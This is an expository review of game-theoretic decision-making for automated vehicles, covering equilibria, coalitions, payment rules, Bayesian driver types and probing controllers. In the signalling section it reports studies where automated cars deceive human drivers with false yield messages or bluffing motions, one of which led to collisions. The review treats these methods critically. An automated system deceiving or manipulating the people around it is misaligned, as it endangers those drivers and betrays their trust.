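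The planner measures how far a pair of trajectories is from equilibrium by adding up the most that each vehicle could save by changing only its own trajectory. At equilibrium, the total is zero. To find such a pair, the planner uses particle swarm optimization. Each particle is a candidate path and speed profile for each vehicle, and it moves towards the best pair it has found and the best pair the swarm has found. Over 100 runs per setting, the average solving time rose from about 20 milliseconds with 50 strategies per vehicle to 49 milliseconds with 160. The total was zero to four decimal places each time. However, the planner checks only a random sample of alternatives, so a better trajectory may exist outside the sample.

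On a test track in Versailles, an automated Renault Zoé and a human-driven car approached an unsignalized intersection from opposite directions, and both turned left. In one trial, the human driver crossed first. The Zoé slowed to about 2 m/s without stopping, then crossed about a second after the other car had left the shared area. In the other trial, the human driver was further away, and the Zoé slowed to 3.5 m/s for the turn and cleared the intersection first. These two trials demonstrate the planner but do not measure its safety. The planner assumes that the human driver weighs safety, comfort and travel time using a cost function structured like its own. So far it handles two vehicles, and Naidja and colleagues expect both the search and the shared safety constraints to become harder with more vehicles.

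## Vehicles that form coalitions and share the gains

Suppose vehicle A has priority because it reaches the crossing just before vehicle B. B carries a passenger who is late for a train, so it would lose the equivalent of 20 seconds by waiting for A, while A would lose only 4 by waiting for B. In a non-cooperative model, A goes first because it has no assurance of a reward for yielding. If the two can make a binding agreement, B can go first and compensate A with the equivalent of 12 seconds. Each then gains the equivalent of 8 seconds, since A receives 12 and loses 4, while B avoids losing 20 and gives up 12.

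The argument for cooperative models depends on trades like this. A controller that minimizes total delay would also send B first, but it would leave A 4 seconds worse off without compensation. A coalition achieves the same total delay and compensates A, which gives A a reason to accept. Connected vehicles are well suited to such trades because they can exchange positions, costs and offers by radio before they reach the crossing.

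The example assumes transferable utility, meaning the members of a group can divide their total payoff among themselves however they like, usually with money or credits. It also assumes that B pays as promised and tells the truth about its passenger.

### Bargaining between two vehicles

The price of 12 seconds comes from the Nash bargaining solution. Let d_A and d_B be the payoffs that A and B get if they fail to agree. The solution is the feasible pair of payoffs x_A and x_B that maximizes

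(x_A − d_A)(x_B − d_B),

with neither vehicle below its disagreement payoff. If utility is transferable and the best total is w, the product is largest when both vehicles gain the same amount, so

x_A = d_A + (w − d_A − d_B)/2,

and likewise for B. Here the disagreement payoffs are 0 and −20, and the best total is −4. The agreement gains 16, or 8 for each vehicle.

The price depends heavily on what would happen without a deal. If A had no priority and both vehicles would otherwise stand still, the disagreement payoffs would be −6 and −30, and B would pay 14. *Pay to change lanes* (2019), which applies bargaining to lane changes by connected vehicles, derives the disagreement point from threats. A chooses the threat that maximizes T_A − T_B, the difference between the threat payoffs, and B chooses the one that minimizes it. A's final payoff is then (w + T_A − T_B)/2.

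In the crossing game, each vehicle's best threat is to go. They each lose 100 in a collision, so neither has an advantage, and they split the loss of 4 equally, with B paying A only 2. *Pay to change lanes* accepts a crash as the threat in its own example, arguing that the vehicles are certain to agree and so never carry it out. That assumption is strong, and a traffic rule is a safer disagreement point because, if negotiation fails, one vehicle waits instead of both colliding.

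### A queue of three vehicles

With three or more vehicles, any division of the gains has to account for the deals that smaller groups could make among themselves. In *Sequencing games*, Curiel, Pederzoli and Tijs (1989) analysed this problem for queues in which each member's cost is proportional to the time until its turn ends. The model is well suited to a crossing that only one vehicle can use at a time.

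Suppose vehicles A, B and C arrive in that order on different arms of the crossing, and each occupies the crossing for 2 seconds. A loses 1 unit per second until it has passed, B loses 3 and C loses 2. A unit could be a cent.

| Order | A's cost | B's cost | C's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (arrival) | 2 | 12 | 12 | 26 |
| B, C, A (cheapest) | 6 | 6 | 8 | 20 |

If all vehicles take equally long to cross, the total loss is smallest when the vehicle that loses most per second of waiting goes first. If crossing times differ, the vehicles go in descending order of loss per second divided by crossing time. Switching to this order saves 6 units in total, but A loses 4 while B gains 6 and C gains 4, so A has to receive at least 4 to agree.

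For the queue, the characteristic function v(S) is the largest saving that group S can make by rearranging its own members. As *A Short Proof of Convexity of Step-out Step-in Sequencing Games* (2021) explains, the main assumption in this line of work is that vehicles outside the group should be no worse off. In the 1989 model, two members may change places only if no outsider stands between them. This gives the following values:

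- v(AB) = 4. B saves 6 by going first and A loses 2.
- v(BC) = 0. B and C are already in the cheaper order.
- v(AC) = 0. B stands between them.
- v(ABC) = 6.

A vehicle on its own saves nothing. The remaining problem is how to share the 6 units.

The core is the set of divisions that give no group a reason to leave. In a game with player set N, a division x belongs to the core if the shares add up to v(N) and, for every group S,

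Σ xᵢ ≥ v(S), summing over the members of S.

A and B can save 4 without C, so together they must get at least 4, and C can get at most 2. Any division within these limits is in the core as long as no share is negative. The core therefore rules out giving C half the gain, for example, but it does not determine a single division.

The Shapley value does. It imagines the players joining one at a time, gives each one the amount it adds on joining, and averages over all possible orders:

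φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over all groups S that do not contain player i, |S| is the size of the group, and n is the number of players. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S have joined before i.

Three vehicles can join a coalition in six orders. A adds nothing in the three orders where it joins before B. It adds 4 in the one order where it joins after B and before C, and 6 in each of the two orders where it joins last. Its average contribution is therefore 16/6, or 2.67, and so is B's. C adds 2 in each of the two orders where it joins last and nothing otherwise, so its share is 0.67. A and B together get 5.33, more than the 4 they could save without C, and the division lies in the core.

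To carry out this division, A receives 6.67 units, of which 4 cover its longer wait. B and C pay 3.33 each. Other rules lead to different payments:

| Rule | Gains of A, B, C | A receives | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2.67, 2.67, 0.67 | 6.67 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Equal gain splitting | 3, 2, 1 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Nash bargaining among all three | 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Equal gain splitting comes from the 1989 paper. The vehicles reach the lowest-cost order through swaps between neighbours, and the two vehicles in each swap share its gain equally. A's swap with B saves 4, and its swap with C saves another 2. Curiel and others note in a later paper that this rule gives a core division for every queue with linear costs. Nash bargaining gives each vehicle a third of the gain because it compares the full agreement only with no agreement and leaves out the deal open to A and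 B. Its division is still in the core here, but at its edge, because C gets 2, the most it can get in any core division.

The Shapley value also lies in the core for every queue of this kind because the games are convex, meaning that a vehicle adds at least as much to a larger group as to any smaller group within it. This strongly supports the cooperative approach, since in many other games the core is empty and some group has a reason to leave however the gains are divided.

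The result depends on how the rules protect vehicles outside a coalition. All three vehicles need 2 seconds, so if A and C changed places, B would still go second and lose nothing. If the rules allow that swap, A and C can save 4 on their own. The Shapley division in the table gives them only 3.33 together, so they would do better by leaving. Equal gain splitting gives them exactly 4, so they would gain nothing by leaving. Slikker (2023), in *The stable gain splitting rule for sequencing situations*, constructed a rule that always yields a core division when groups have more freedom to reorder themselves.

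At a busy intersection, whole streams of vehicles gain or lose time when the order changes. In *Pay for Intersection Priority* (2020), Lin and Jabari have the vehicles that gain time pay those that lose it. Each vehicle pays in proportion to the value of its gain or receives money in proportion to its loss. If B and C in the queue split the net gain of 6 equally with A, they would owe A 7 units in total. B's gain is 6 and C's is 4, so B would pay 4.2 and C 2.8. Lin and Jabari show how to combine these payments with ordinary signal phases, a system in which vehicles reserve the crossing, and control of a whole road network.

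### Coalitions that form and break up at a merge

Hang, Lv and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperative Decision Making of Connected Automated Vehicles at Multi-lane Merging Zone*, applied coalitions to cars whose steering and acceleration are modelled in detail. In their scenario, car V1 is trying to merge from an on-ramp into the nearer of two main lanes. V2, in that lane, can let it in by braking or by moving to the far lane, where V3 can only speed up or slow down. Each car's cost function is a weighted sum of terms for safety, comfort and efficiency, with weights that depend on its driving style. An aggressive car gives 80% of the weight to efficiency and 10% each to safety and comfort. A moderate car gives 50% to safety and 20% to efficiency, and a conservative car gives 70% to safety and 10% to efficiency.

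The cars can act alone, form a partial coalition such as V1 with V2, or all join a grand coalition. Members of a coalition choose the manoeuvres that minimize the sum of their costs over a short planning period. Cars that follow each other closely in one lane and have the same driving style act as a single player, and the car behind copies the decision of the car in front after a short delay. The algorithm begins with the grand coalition. Each player compares its Shapley share of the coalition's cost with the cost of acting alone, and leaves if the share is higher.

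In the first simulation, Hang and colleagues compared the two extremes, three separate cars and a grand coalition. They ran this comparison once with three moderate cars and once with V1 aggressive.

| Cost | All moderate, alone | All moderate, together | V1 aggressive, alone | V1 aggressive, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 62,598 | 62,196 | 71,527 | 72,903 |
| V2 | 55,560 | 55,086 | 68,933 | 67,071 |
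| V3 | 48,521 | 47,983 | 65,914 | 64,297 |
| Total | 166,679 | 165,265 | 206,374 | 204,271 |

The coalition lowered the total by about 1% in both cases. With three moderate cars, every car gained. In the other case, the aggressive V1 lost 1,376 by joining, mainly because it had to drive more slowly, and Hang and colleagues conclude that it would stay out.

The same figures suggest that V1 should have joined and received compensation. V2 and V3 together saved 3,479, enough to cover V1's loss and leave 2,103 for the three to share. The model already treats the costs of different cars as comparable, because it adds them up, but it doesn't include payments between cars.

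The Shapley test should have given the same result. If merging two groups never raises their total cost, no car's Shapley share can exceed its cost alone, because a car never adds more than its cost alone to any group it joins. The explanation for V1's departure seems to use the cost V1 itself incurs, which rises with its slower speed, instead of its Shapley share. The paper uses the Shapley value only as a condition for membership. No car pays another, and the cars that stay together minimize their joint cost.

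A second simulation had five cars, with V4 following V1 on the ramp and V5 following V3 in the far lane. When all were moderate, they formed a grand coalition, and V2 slowed down and changed lanes to make room. When V3 and V5 were aggressive, they left the coalition as a pair and did not let V2 move over, so V2 could only brake while V1 and V4 sped up to merge. With a conservative V2 and four moderate cars, the coalition split into V2 and the two pairs, and V2 braked early instead of changing lanes. A decision took about 0.07 seconds on average, compared with 0.06 for three cars.

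### Partial membership at an intersection

In their 2022 paper on unsignalized intersections, Hang and colleagues let a car belong to the grand coalition to a degree. The model is a fuzzy coalitional game. Car i takes part in the coalition with a weight pᵢ between 0 and 1 and keeps the remaining 1 − pᵢ for its own interest. The coalition minimizes

p₁V¹ + p₂V² + … + pₙVⁿ,

where Vⁱ is the cost to car i, while each car also minimizes its own cost. If the algorithm finds no solution that leaves a car at least as well off as it would be alone, it sets that car's participation to zero and tries again.

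A car's participation p follows a bell curve in its aggressiveness κ, which runs from −1 to 1. With the paper's parameters, p = e^(−πκ²). A car of average temperament (κ = 0) participates fully, but participation falls to about 13% for both a pushy car with κ = 0.8 and a very cautious one with κ = −0.8. This symmetry is odd, since the paper gives no reason why cautious drivers should care as little for the common good as pushy ones.

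A more aggressive car also gives efficiency more weight in its own cost. In a simulation with three cars, the group's speed was 4.42 m/s when all were cautious, 5.28 m/s when all were average and 6.37 m/s when all were aggressive. The shortest time to collision in the aggressive group was 1.72 seconds, above the model's lower limit of 1.5 seconds.

A test with four cars compared the fuzzy coalition with no coalition and with a grand coalition. V1 had an aggressiveness of 0.8, and the others were close to average. The speeds below are root mean squares, in metres per second.

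| Model | V1 | V2 | V3 | V4 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each car alone | 6.29 | 3.09 | 4.01 | 5.31 | 4.83 |
| Fuzzy coalition | 6.14 | 3.35 | 4.29 | 5.35 | 4.96 |
| Grand coalition | 6.07 | 4.02 | 4.85 | 5.74 | 5.23 |

The grand coalition slowed V1 by 3% and sped up V2 by 30%. The fuzzy coalition slowed V1 less but achieved only about a third of the possible improvement in group speed. A payment to V1 could in principle have secured the whole improvement. The grand coalition also brought some cars closer together, reducing the smallest distance between V1 and V3 from 4.63 to 3.72 metres.

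In the largest test, eight cars with ten conflicts averaged 5.77 m/s under the fuzzy coalition and 4.60 m/s under an existing scheme in which cars resolve conflicts without a central manager. All eight cars went faster under the coalition, but the time to collision shortened in four of the ten conflicts. The two schemes differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of forming a coalition.

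Although the model provides for Shapley shares, Hang and colleagues report no shares or payments. Their tables contain speeds, accelerations, distances and times to collision. All the tests in both papers were simulations in which every vehicle was connected and automated.

### Truck platoons that divide money

In truck platooning, as in yielding at a crossing, one vehicle bears the burden and the others benefit. Trucks in a platoon drive close together to reduce air resistance. The followers save energy, while the leader saves little or nothing, so a carrier has no reason to lead unless the others pay it.

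Bai, Ru and colleagues (2025), in *Stable and fair benefit allocation in mixed-energy truck platooning*, calculated these payments in euros for platoons of fuel-powered and electric trucks, each owned by a different carrier. They assumed that every follower saves 10% of its energy. On a 300 km trip, this is worth €21 to a fuel truck and €14.40 to an electric one. An electric truck should lead because it gives up the smaller saving.

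A platoon of two electric and three fuel trucks saves €77.40, of which €14.40 comes from the electric follower and €63 from the three fuel trucks. If the trucks split into a pair and a group of three, they save between €56.40 and €63 in total. In this model, the grand coalition is always best, up to the size that safety allows, because merging two platoons always turns one leader into a follower.

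Let N_e and N_f be the numbers of electric and fuel trucks, N their total, and ε_e and ε_f the savings of a follower of each type. The Shapley value reduces to two short formulas:

- each electric truck gets (1 − 1/N_e)ε_e + (N_f/(N·N_e))ε_f
- each fuel truck gets (1 − 1/N)ε_f

In the platoon of five, each electric truck gets €13.50 and each fuel truck €16.80. The leader receives its €13.50 from the others. The three fuel trucks pay €4.20 each, and the electric follower pays €0.90.

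Bai and colleagues prove that, with at least two electric trucks, these shares lie in the core if

ε_e/ε_f ≥ N_f/N.

The division is stable because fuel trucks make up 0.6 of the platoon, which is below the savings ratio of 0.69. Adding two more fuel trucks would raise the proportion to 0.71 and make the division unstable. Each electric truck would then get €14.70, although the second one adds only €14.40 to the platoon's savings, so the other six trucks would together be 30 cents better off without it. The same comparison shows that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient, because whenever it fails, an electric truck receives more than it adds to the savings.

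For such cases, the paper proposes a fallback that stays in the core. The leader receives as much as an electric follower saves, and each follower contributes the same fraction of its savings to fund this. In the platoon of seven, the leader gets €14.40, the electric follower about €12.66 and each fuel truck about €18.47. To keep the platoon stable, the two electric trucks no longer get the same amount, although they are identical. In tests with twelve trucks and a wide range of savings ratios, the fallback differed from the Shapley shares by 6% on average. An equal split and the plain Shapley value were often unstable.

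These calculations use assumed savings rather than records of payments between carriers. They assume that every truck of a type saves the same amount, that everyone knows that amount, and that no truck has to wait for the others. Carriers at a hub have time to agree on such a contract before departure. The savings are also easier to predict than how much a few seconds' delay matters to a stranger at a crossing.

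### The number of possible coalitions

An obvious objection to cooperative models is that the number of ways to group vehicles grows quickly with the number of vehicles. Three vehicles can divide into groups in 5 ways (all separate, all together, or any one apart from the other two), while ten can do so in 115,975. The Shapley value is calculated from the orders in which vehicles can join a coalition, and the number of these orders grows even faster.

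| Vehicles | Possible coalitions | Ways to divide into groups | Joining orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 31 | 52 | 120 |
| 8 | 255 | 4,140 | 40,320 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 115,975 | 3,628,800 |

The Shapley formula needs the value of every coalition, although a program does not have to go through the joining orders one by one. In traffic, finding each value means solving an optimization problem. The intersection model of Hang and colleagues took about 0.02 seconds per decision with three cars. At that speed, valuing all 255 coalitions of eight cars would take about 5 seconds, and the cars would have reached the crossing by then. If a coalition's value also depends on how the remaining vehicles organize themselves, each coalition has several values, and the calculation takes even longer.

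Some games have enough structure to avoid the search. In the queue, sorting the vehicles by urgency gives the order with the lowest total cost, and equal gain splitting requires only the gain from each pair of vehicles, or 45 values for ten vehicles. In their later paper, Curiel and others find a core division for a class of scheduling problems from the values of only 2n − 1 coalitions, or 19 for ten players. The platoon formulas need no list of coalitions. But these shortcuts depend on simple costs and do not carry over directly to cars that choose their own paths and speeds.

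For those cars, engineers can keep the groups small. At the merge, Hang and colleagues include only the merging car and the neighbours it affects, and they combine close followers into one player. Five cars can form groups in 52 ways, but combining them into one player per lane leaves three players, which can form groups in only 5 ways. In the intersection model, a car's safety cost excludes vehicles that pose little risk to it. With three cars, this cut the computing time from 0.041 to 0.021 seconds per step.

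Limiting coalitions to small groups loses some of the gain. If only pairs could form, A and B would swap places, C would stay last, and the total cost would be 22 instead of 20.

Merge-and-split rules form coalitions without checking every possible way to group the players. Separate groups merge if merging does not raise their total cost, and a coalition splits if its members would do better apart. The process stops when no more merges or splits meet these conditions. These rules are rare in work on intersections. Qin and colleagues list only one study that uses them, with signal phases as the players.

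In the queue, the rule finds the best order even if only two groups can combine at a time. A and B combine first and save 4, then C joins them, which saves another 2. This also works for longer queues, because in any order that is not the best, at least one pair of neighbours can gain by swapping places. It is not guaranteed to work in a highway merge, where V2 may be able to make room for V1 only if V3 also slows down. In that case, no pair can gain anything unless the third vehicle agrees too. A rule that tests only pairs would stop before finding this coalition, and testing larger groups brings back part of the search that the rule was meant to avoid.

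## Independent vehicles that must guess each other's aims

A human driver approaching a crossing has made no agreement with the other vehicles and has told them nothing about the trip. An automated car can measure the driver's position and speed, but not whether the driver is hurried, cautious or looking at a phone. Suppose vehicle A relies on the complete-information equilibrium in which it goes and B yields. If one driver in ten is inattentive and goes whatever A does, A collides in a tenth of these encounters, and its average loss rises from zero to 10 seconds.

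A could avoid this by treating every driver as inattentive, but it would then yield to everyone and might never cross in steady traffic. A model with incomplete information instead gives A a probability for each kind of driver B might be. A can then yield to drivers who seem dangerous and go ahead of the rest, without an agreement or a radio link. This is the main argument for such models wherever automated cars meet human drivers.

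### Types, priors and equilibrium

In Harsanyi's construction, an opening lottery draws each player's type from a distribution p, called the prior. Player i knows its own type tᵢ and can use p to calculate the probability p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) that the others have types t₋ᵢ. A strategy sᵢ assigns an action to every type player i might have, including those it did not draw, because the others don't know which type it drew and must plan for all of them.

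The strategies form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every type tᵢ, the action sᵢ(tᵢ) is the choice of aᵢ that maximizes

Σ p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) · uᵢ(aᵢ, s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ), tᵢ, t₋ᵢ).

The sum runs over all combinations of the other players' types, and uᵢ is player i's payoff. Each type of each player therefore gets the highest average payoff it can, given its beliefs and the others' strategies.

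In the crossing game, suppose A has one type and B has two. An attentive B has the payoffs in the original table, and an inattentive B always goes. The prior probability that B is inattentive is 10%. A prefers to yield whenever the chance that B goes is above 1/17, or about 5.9%. Even if an attentive B yields, that chance is 10%, so A always yields. An attentive B's best reply is to go, so both types of B go. This is the only equilibrium, even when A can randomize.

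A's uncertainty about B thus determines who goes first, which complete information leaves undecided. It also helps attentive drivers, who go first because A cannot tell them from inattentive ones.

### Updating a belief from motion

A can do better by watching B approach. Suppose attentive drivers slow down 90% of the time and inattentive ones 20%. If B slows, Bayes' rule gives the probability that B is inattentive as

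(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.02/0.83, or about 2.4%.

If B does not slow, it is (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.08/0.17, or about 47%.

| What A has seen | How often | Belief that B is inattentive | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | 10% | Yield |
| B slows | 83% | 2.4% | Go |
| B does not slow | 17% | 47% | Yield |

After seeing B slow, A loses 2.4 seconds on average by going and almost 6 by yielding, assuming that an attentive driver who has slowed then lets A pass. This assumption is needed because both passing orders are equilibria again once the belief is below 1/17, though slowing is a natural hint about which order B expects. Over all encounters, watching B reduces A's average loss from 4 seconds to about 2.7.

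With a more realistic collision loss of 10,000 seconds, A should go only if the chance that B goes is below 1/1,667, so A's estimate of 2.4% is far too high. Each time B slows, the odds that B is inattentive shrink to 0.2/0.9, or 22%, of what they were. Starting from odds of 1 to 9, A would need four independent observations of B slowing to get below that threshold. Four camera frames of the same braking are not independent, because they all record one decision by the driver.

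### Motion that can bluff

The figures of 90% and 20% describe drivers' habits, but an attentive B who knows how A decides has a reason to change its habits. If B slows, A goes and B loses 4 seconds. If B keeps its speed, A concludes that B is probably inattentive and yields, and B loses nothing.

If every attentive driver stops slowing for this reason, A's belief that a driver who keeps their speed is inattentive becomes 0.08/0.98, about 8.2%. This is still above 5.9%, so A yields and the bluff works. With a prior of 5%, the belief would be only about 4%, and A could reasonably go and expect an attentive driver to brake. The bluff is secure only if more than about 7% of drivers are inattentive.

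In a signalling game, a sender with private information chooses a signal, and a receiver updates its belief and acts. *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Crosato, Tian and colleagues, 2023) calls communication implicit if it changes the sender's movement, as braking does, and explicit if it does not, as with a message on a display. Bluffing by motion is risky because a driver who keeps speed for too long can no longer stop, while a false message has no immediate penalty.

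Liu, Sun and Tian (2025), in *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?*, studied false messages meant to make an encounter safer. They applied a signalling game to 484 recorded encounters in Shanghai between a car turning left and one going straight, imagining that the car going straight was automated and had an external display. They calculated that a false message could widen the time gap between the cars in 40 encounters (8.3%). In 28 of the 40, the display shows a message that the automated car will yield, the human driver brakes to let it pass anyway, and the automated car goes first. Among encounters with gaps below 3 seconds, the false messages raised the calculated average gap from 2.12 to 2.23 seconds. The gain is small and the method is risky, because a driver who accepts the offer meets a car that does not stop. In a driving simulator, they also found that the display made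 encounters less efficient when participants had little trust in it.

An automated car can bluff with its motion too. In *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy*, Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong (2025) simulated a car that nudges forward at a junction to make human drivers more careful. The car plans to go in 20% of encounters and to stop in the rest. A human driver who drives on recklessly gains 1 if the car stops and loses 3 if it goes. A driver who waits until the way is clear loses 1 if the car stops and nothing if it goes. The driver therefore waits only if the car is at least 40% likely to go.

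The car always nudges when it means to go, and it also nudges in about 22% of the encounters in which it means to stop, so nearly half of all nudges are bluffs. The simulated drivers give a nudge only 60% of the weight it should have under Bayes' rule, so after a nudge their belief that the car means to go rises to exactly 40%. They drove carefully in 38% of encounters, and there were no collisions. In theory, they would drive carefully in 20% of encounters if the car nudged only when it meant to go.

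When the car assumed full trust, it moved forward 1.45 units instead of the required 1.64. This did not persuade the drivers to yield, but the car went anyway, and 20.3% of encounters ended in a collision. The method is fragile because it leaves the driver indifferent between yielding and going, so a small error in the car's assumptions reverses the driver's decision. Before going, the car could also have checked whether the driver was slowing.

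Peng and colleagues consider the method transparent because the car commits to a public rule for when it nudges. Drivers would have to know that rule or learn it from experience, which the simulation could not test because it included no human participants. They also warn that strategies that influence drivers at first tend to lose their effect over repeated encounters, as people learn what the car does. The rates in A's table could change in the same way.

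### Estimating aggressiveness and roles

Most driving models of this class ignore bluffing and treat the other driver's type as a fixed quantity to estimate. Aggressiveness was an early choice for this type. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022), a review, describes a model by Zhang and colleagues that estimates how aggressive the surrounding drivers are and uses this estimate in a Bayesian game. Deng (2022), in *Application of Game Theory to Interactive Lane Change Decision Making*, took a similar approach for highways. A statistical model trained on recorded driving estimates each neighbour's style during the drive, and the car uses the estimate in a game with incomplete information to decide when to change lanes. In simulation, the estimate helped the car change lanes more efficiently and still safely.

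A car can estimate leader and follower roles by the same method. Car A starts by treating B as equally likely to be the leader or the follower, computes what B would do in each role, and raises the probability of the role that better matches B's movement. This reduces the main problem with Stackelberg models, which is that both cars may try to lead, but doesn't eliminate it. Two cars that estimate each other's role at the same moment can both decide to follow, and then both decide to lead.

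### Concern for others as a hidden weight

A type can also include how much a driver cares about other people's delays. Psychologists measure this as social value orientation, and *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (2024) credits Schwarting and colleagues with introducing it to robotics in 2019. Driving models usually express it as the angle φ from Lin and Tian's survey, weighting a driver's own reward by cos φ and the other driver's by sin φ. At 90 degrees, the driver is an altruist who cares only about the other driver's reward. A competitive driver has a negative angle and gains from the other's loss.

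*Interaction-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merging Scenario* (2023) gives each driver two hidden parameters, one for personal goals and one for cooperativeness. The two are hard to distinguish in a single encounter. In the crossing game, a driver who loses 4 seconds by waiting prefers to let A go first if φ is above 45 degrees. If the driver has a late passenger and waiting is equivalent to losing 20 seconds, the threshold rises to about 79 degrees. So if B lets A go first, A cannot tell whether B is considerate or has time to spare. This may not matter for the current decision, but it does if A uses the estimate to predict B's next move.

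The formula also gives strange results for competitive drivers. At −45 degrees, a driver counts the other's loss as an equal gain, so a collision in which each loses 100 has a payoff of zero, while yielding to a car that goes has a payoff of about −2.8. In the crossing game, any driver with an angle below about −44 degrees therefore goes whatever A does, just as an inattentive driver would. A model of this kind needs either a limit on the angle or a collision penalty that the driver's attitude to others cannot cancel.

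### Prediction and game in one loop

Modern cars already have learned models that predict several possible paths for each nearby vehicle. Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, published in December 2025, combined such a predictor with a game in a method called Bayesian iterative best response (BIBeR). It works as follows:

1. A neural network predicts five paths for each surrounding vehicle, with a probability for each. It predicts each vehicle separately, without considering how they respond to one another.
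2. A rule-based planner proposes 128 paths for the automated car. All paths cover the next four seconds.
3. Each path receives a reward R for progress and comfort, with penalties for colliding with or coming close to the paths that the other vehicles are likely to take.
4. The algorithm multiplies the weight of each path by e^(cR), starting with the automated car's paths and then going through the other vehicles. After ten rounds, the car takes its best path.

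Repeated best responses approximate a Nash equilibrium. The number c is the algorithm's confidence in its revised prediction for a vehicle. At each moment, the algorithm uses Bayes' rule to update c, comparing the vehicle's actual movement with the revised and original predictions. If the original has been more accurate, c falls, and the algorithm changes that vehicle's paths less. This update is the only Bayesian part of the method. The method has no types and no belief about a driver's character, so it is not a Bayesian game in Harsanyi's sense, although it deals with the same uncertainty.

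Distelzweig and colleagues compared BIBeR with the planner that supplies its proposals. That planner can also choose among the proposals without a game. The other vehicles had learned simulated drivers that react to the car. Higher scores are better.

| Test set | Planner without the game | BIBeR |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive lane changes | 63.4 | 70.0 |
| Hard scenarios | 75.0 | 75.7 |
| Standard validation scenarios | 88.5 | 87.4 |
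| Randomly chosen scenarios | 89.5 | 86.5 |

The 11% gain in interactive lane changes supports the argument for modelling how other vehicles respond, but it comes from only 30 scenarios. It also cannot be attributed to the game alone, because BIBeR has a learned predictor as well, while the planner on its own assumes that other vehicles keep a constant velocity. In routine traffic, where there is less to negotiate, BIBeR did slightly worse. The confidence estimate improved the time-to-collision scores, especially in lane changes, but had no consistent effect on the other scores.

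### Moving in order to learn

A car that waits for evidence may wait a long time, because two cautious drivers reveal little about themselves. It can instead act in a way that makes the other driver react, which researchers call probing. For example, A can edge forward, which gives B a reason to brake only if B is paying attention.

Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, designed a controller that decides for itself how much to probe. It represents the other driver's character by a single hidden number, such as a degree of aggressiveness, and keeps an estimate of this number and its variance P. From the variance it computes the clarity of its belief,

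β = 1/(1 + P),

which approaches 1 as the uncertainty disappears. When the controller compares plans, it adds a penalty proportional to 1 − β for each future step. It therefore accepts some delay in order to learn about the driver, but less and less as the belief sharpens, and no separate rule has to tell it when to stop. Wang and colleagues prove that the extra cost of probing is at most a constant times the current value of 1 − β, plus any error in solving the planning problem.

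The safety margin also depends on this variance. The controller calculates the average margin in the worst 5% of outcomes and requires it to exceed a fixed minimum plus an amount proportional to P. The more uncertain the car is, the more distance it keeps while it probes. The requirement is soft, so the controller can violate it but incurs a penalty.

The tests covered lane merging and an unsignalized intersection, with 500 simulated runs per method in each. The controller succeeded in 94.6% of merges and 93.2% of crossings, with collisions in 1.2% and 1.4%. The strongest of the four rival methods succeeded in 92.6% and 91.6%, with collisions in 1.4% and 1.6%. The difference in collisions is one crash in each scenario, which is too small to show that the controller is safer. The rival also finished sooner, taking 6.5 seconds at the intersection instead of 7.5.

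A further 2,880 runs compared the full controller with simplified versions, and they bear on the objection that probing creates danger.

| Controller | Success | Collisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats its best estimate as certain | 78.4% | 5.6% | 5.0 s |
| Fixed safety margin | 86.7% | 0.5% | 7.9 s |
| Probing without the adaptive margin | 88.2% | 2.1% | 6.2 s |
| Probing with the adaptive margin | 92.9% | 0.9% | 5.6 s |

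Among the versions that probed, the adaptive margin cut collisions by more than half. But the version with a fixed margin, which gathered the least information about the other driver, had the fewest collisions of any version. Its caution added over two seconds per encounter and left more runs unfinished.

In the crossing game, seeing whether B slows saves A about 1.3 seconds on average, but A may have to edge forward to get that reaction. Each percentage point of collision risk counts as a one-second loss, so A should not probe this way if it raises the chance of a collision by more than 1.3 percentage points. With a higher collision loss, the acceptable risk is much smaller. Probing is easiest to justify when the first movement is small and reversible, such as creeping at walking pace while still outside B's path.

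The controller is not yet ready for a real car. Finding a plan took 0.32 seconds in the merge and 0.65 seconds at the intersection, both longer than the simulation's 0.1-second time step. The tests involved only two vehicles and assumed that the driver's character stays the same throughout the encounter, which would not hold if, for example, the driver looked up from a phone halfway through.

### Learning to drive among hidden types

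A car can learn in advance how to act among drivers of many kinds, instead of calculating beliefs about them during the drive. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy this way in Gigaflow, a traffic simulator. In self-play, copies of one neural network control all the vehicles and improve by trial and error. A full training run covered 1.6 billion km, with up to 150 road users in each simulated world.

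Each simulated driver has its own randomly drawn weights for reaching its goal, avoiding collisions, keeping to its lane and obeying signals. Some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. A driver knows its own weights and observes the sizes, positions, orientations and speeds of nearby vehicles, but "neither their goals nor conditioning", which includes their reward weights. This setup closely matches Harsanyi's lottery. Training pushes each type towards the action that does best on average against the others, but isn't guaranteed to reach a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

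The simulated drivers also lack some of the evidence that A uses in the crossing example. They cannot see other vehicles' acceleration, and the network has no memory of earlier moments, so a driver can see that B is slow but not that B has slowed down. Any inference about B's type has to rely on what the driver sees at a single moment.

In simulation, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that the trained policy drove more than 3 million km between incidents on average, or 17.5 years of continuous driving. They used less noise than in training and set the weights of all drivers to favour safety, so the figure is weak evidence about encounters with reckless types. In a separate benchmark that uses recorded real scenes, where simple rules control the other vehicles, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The researchers judged only five of these collisions to be avoidable and the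 policy's fault.

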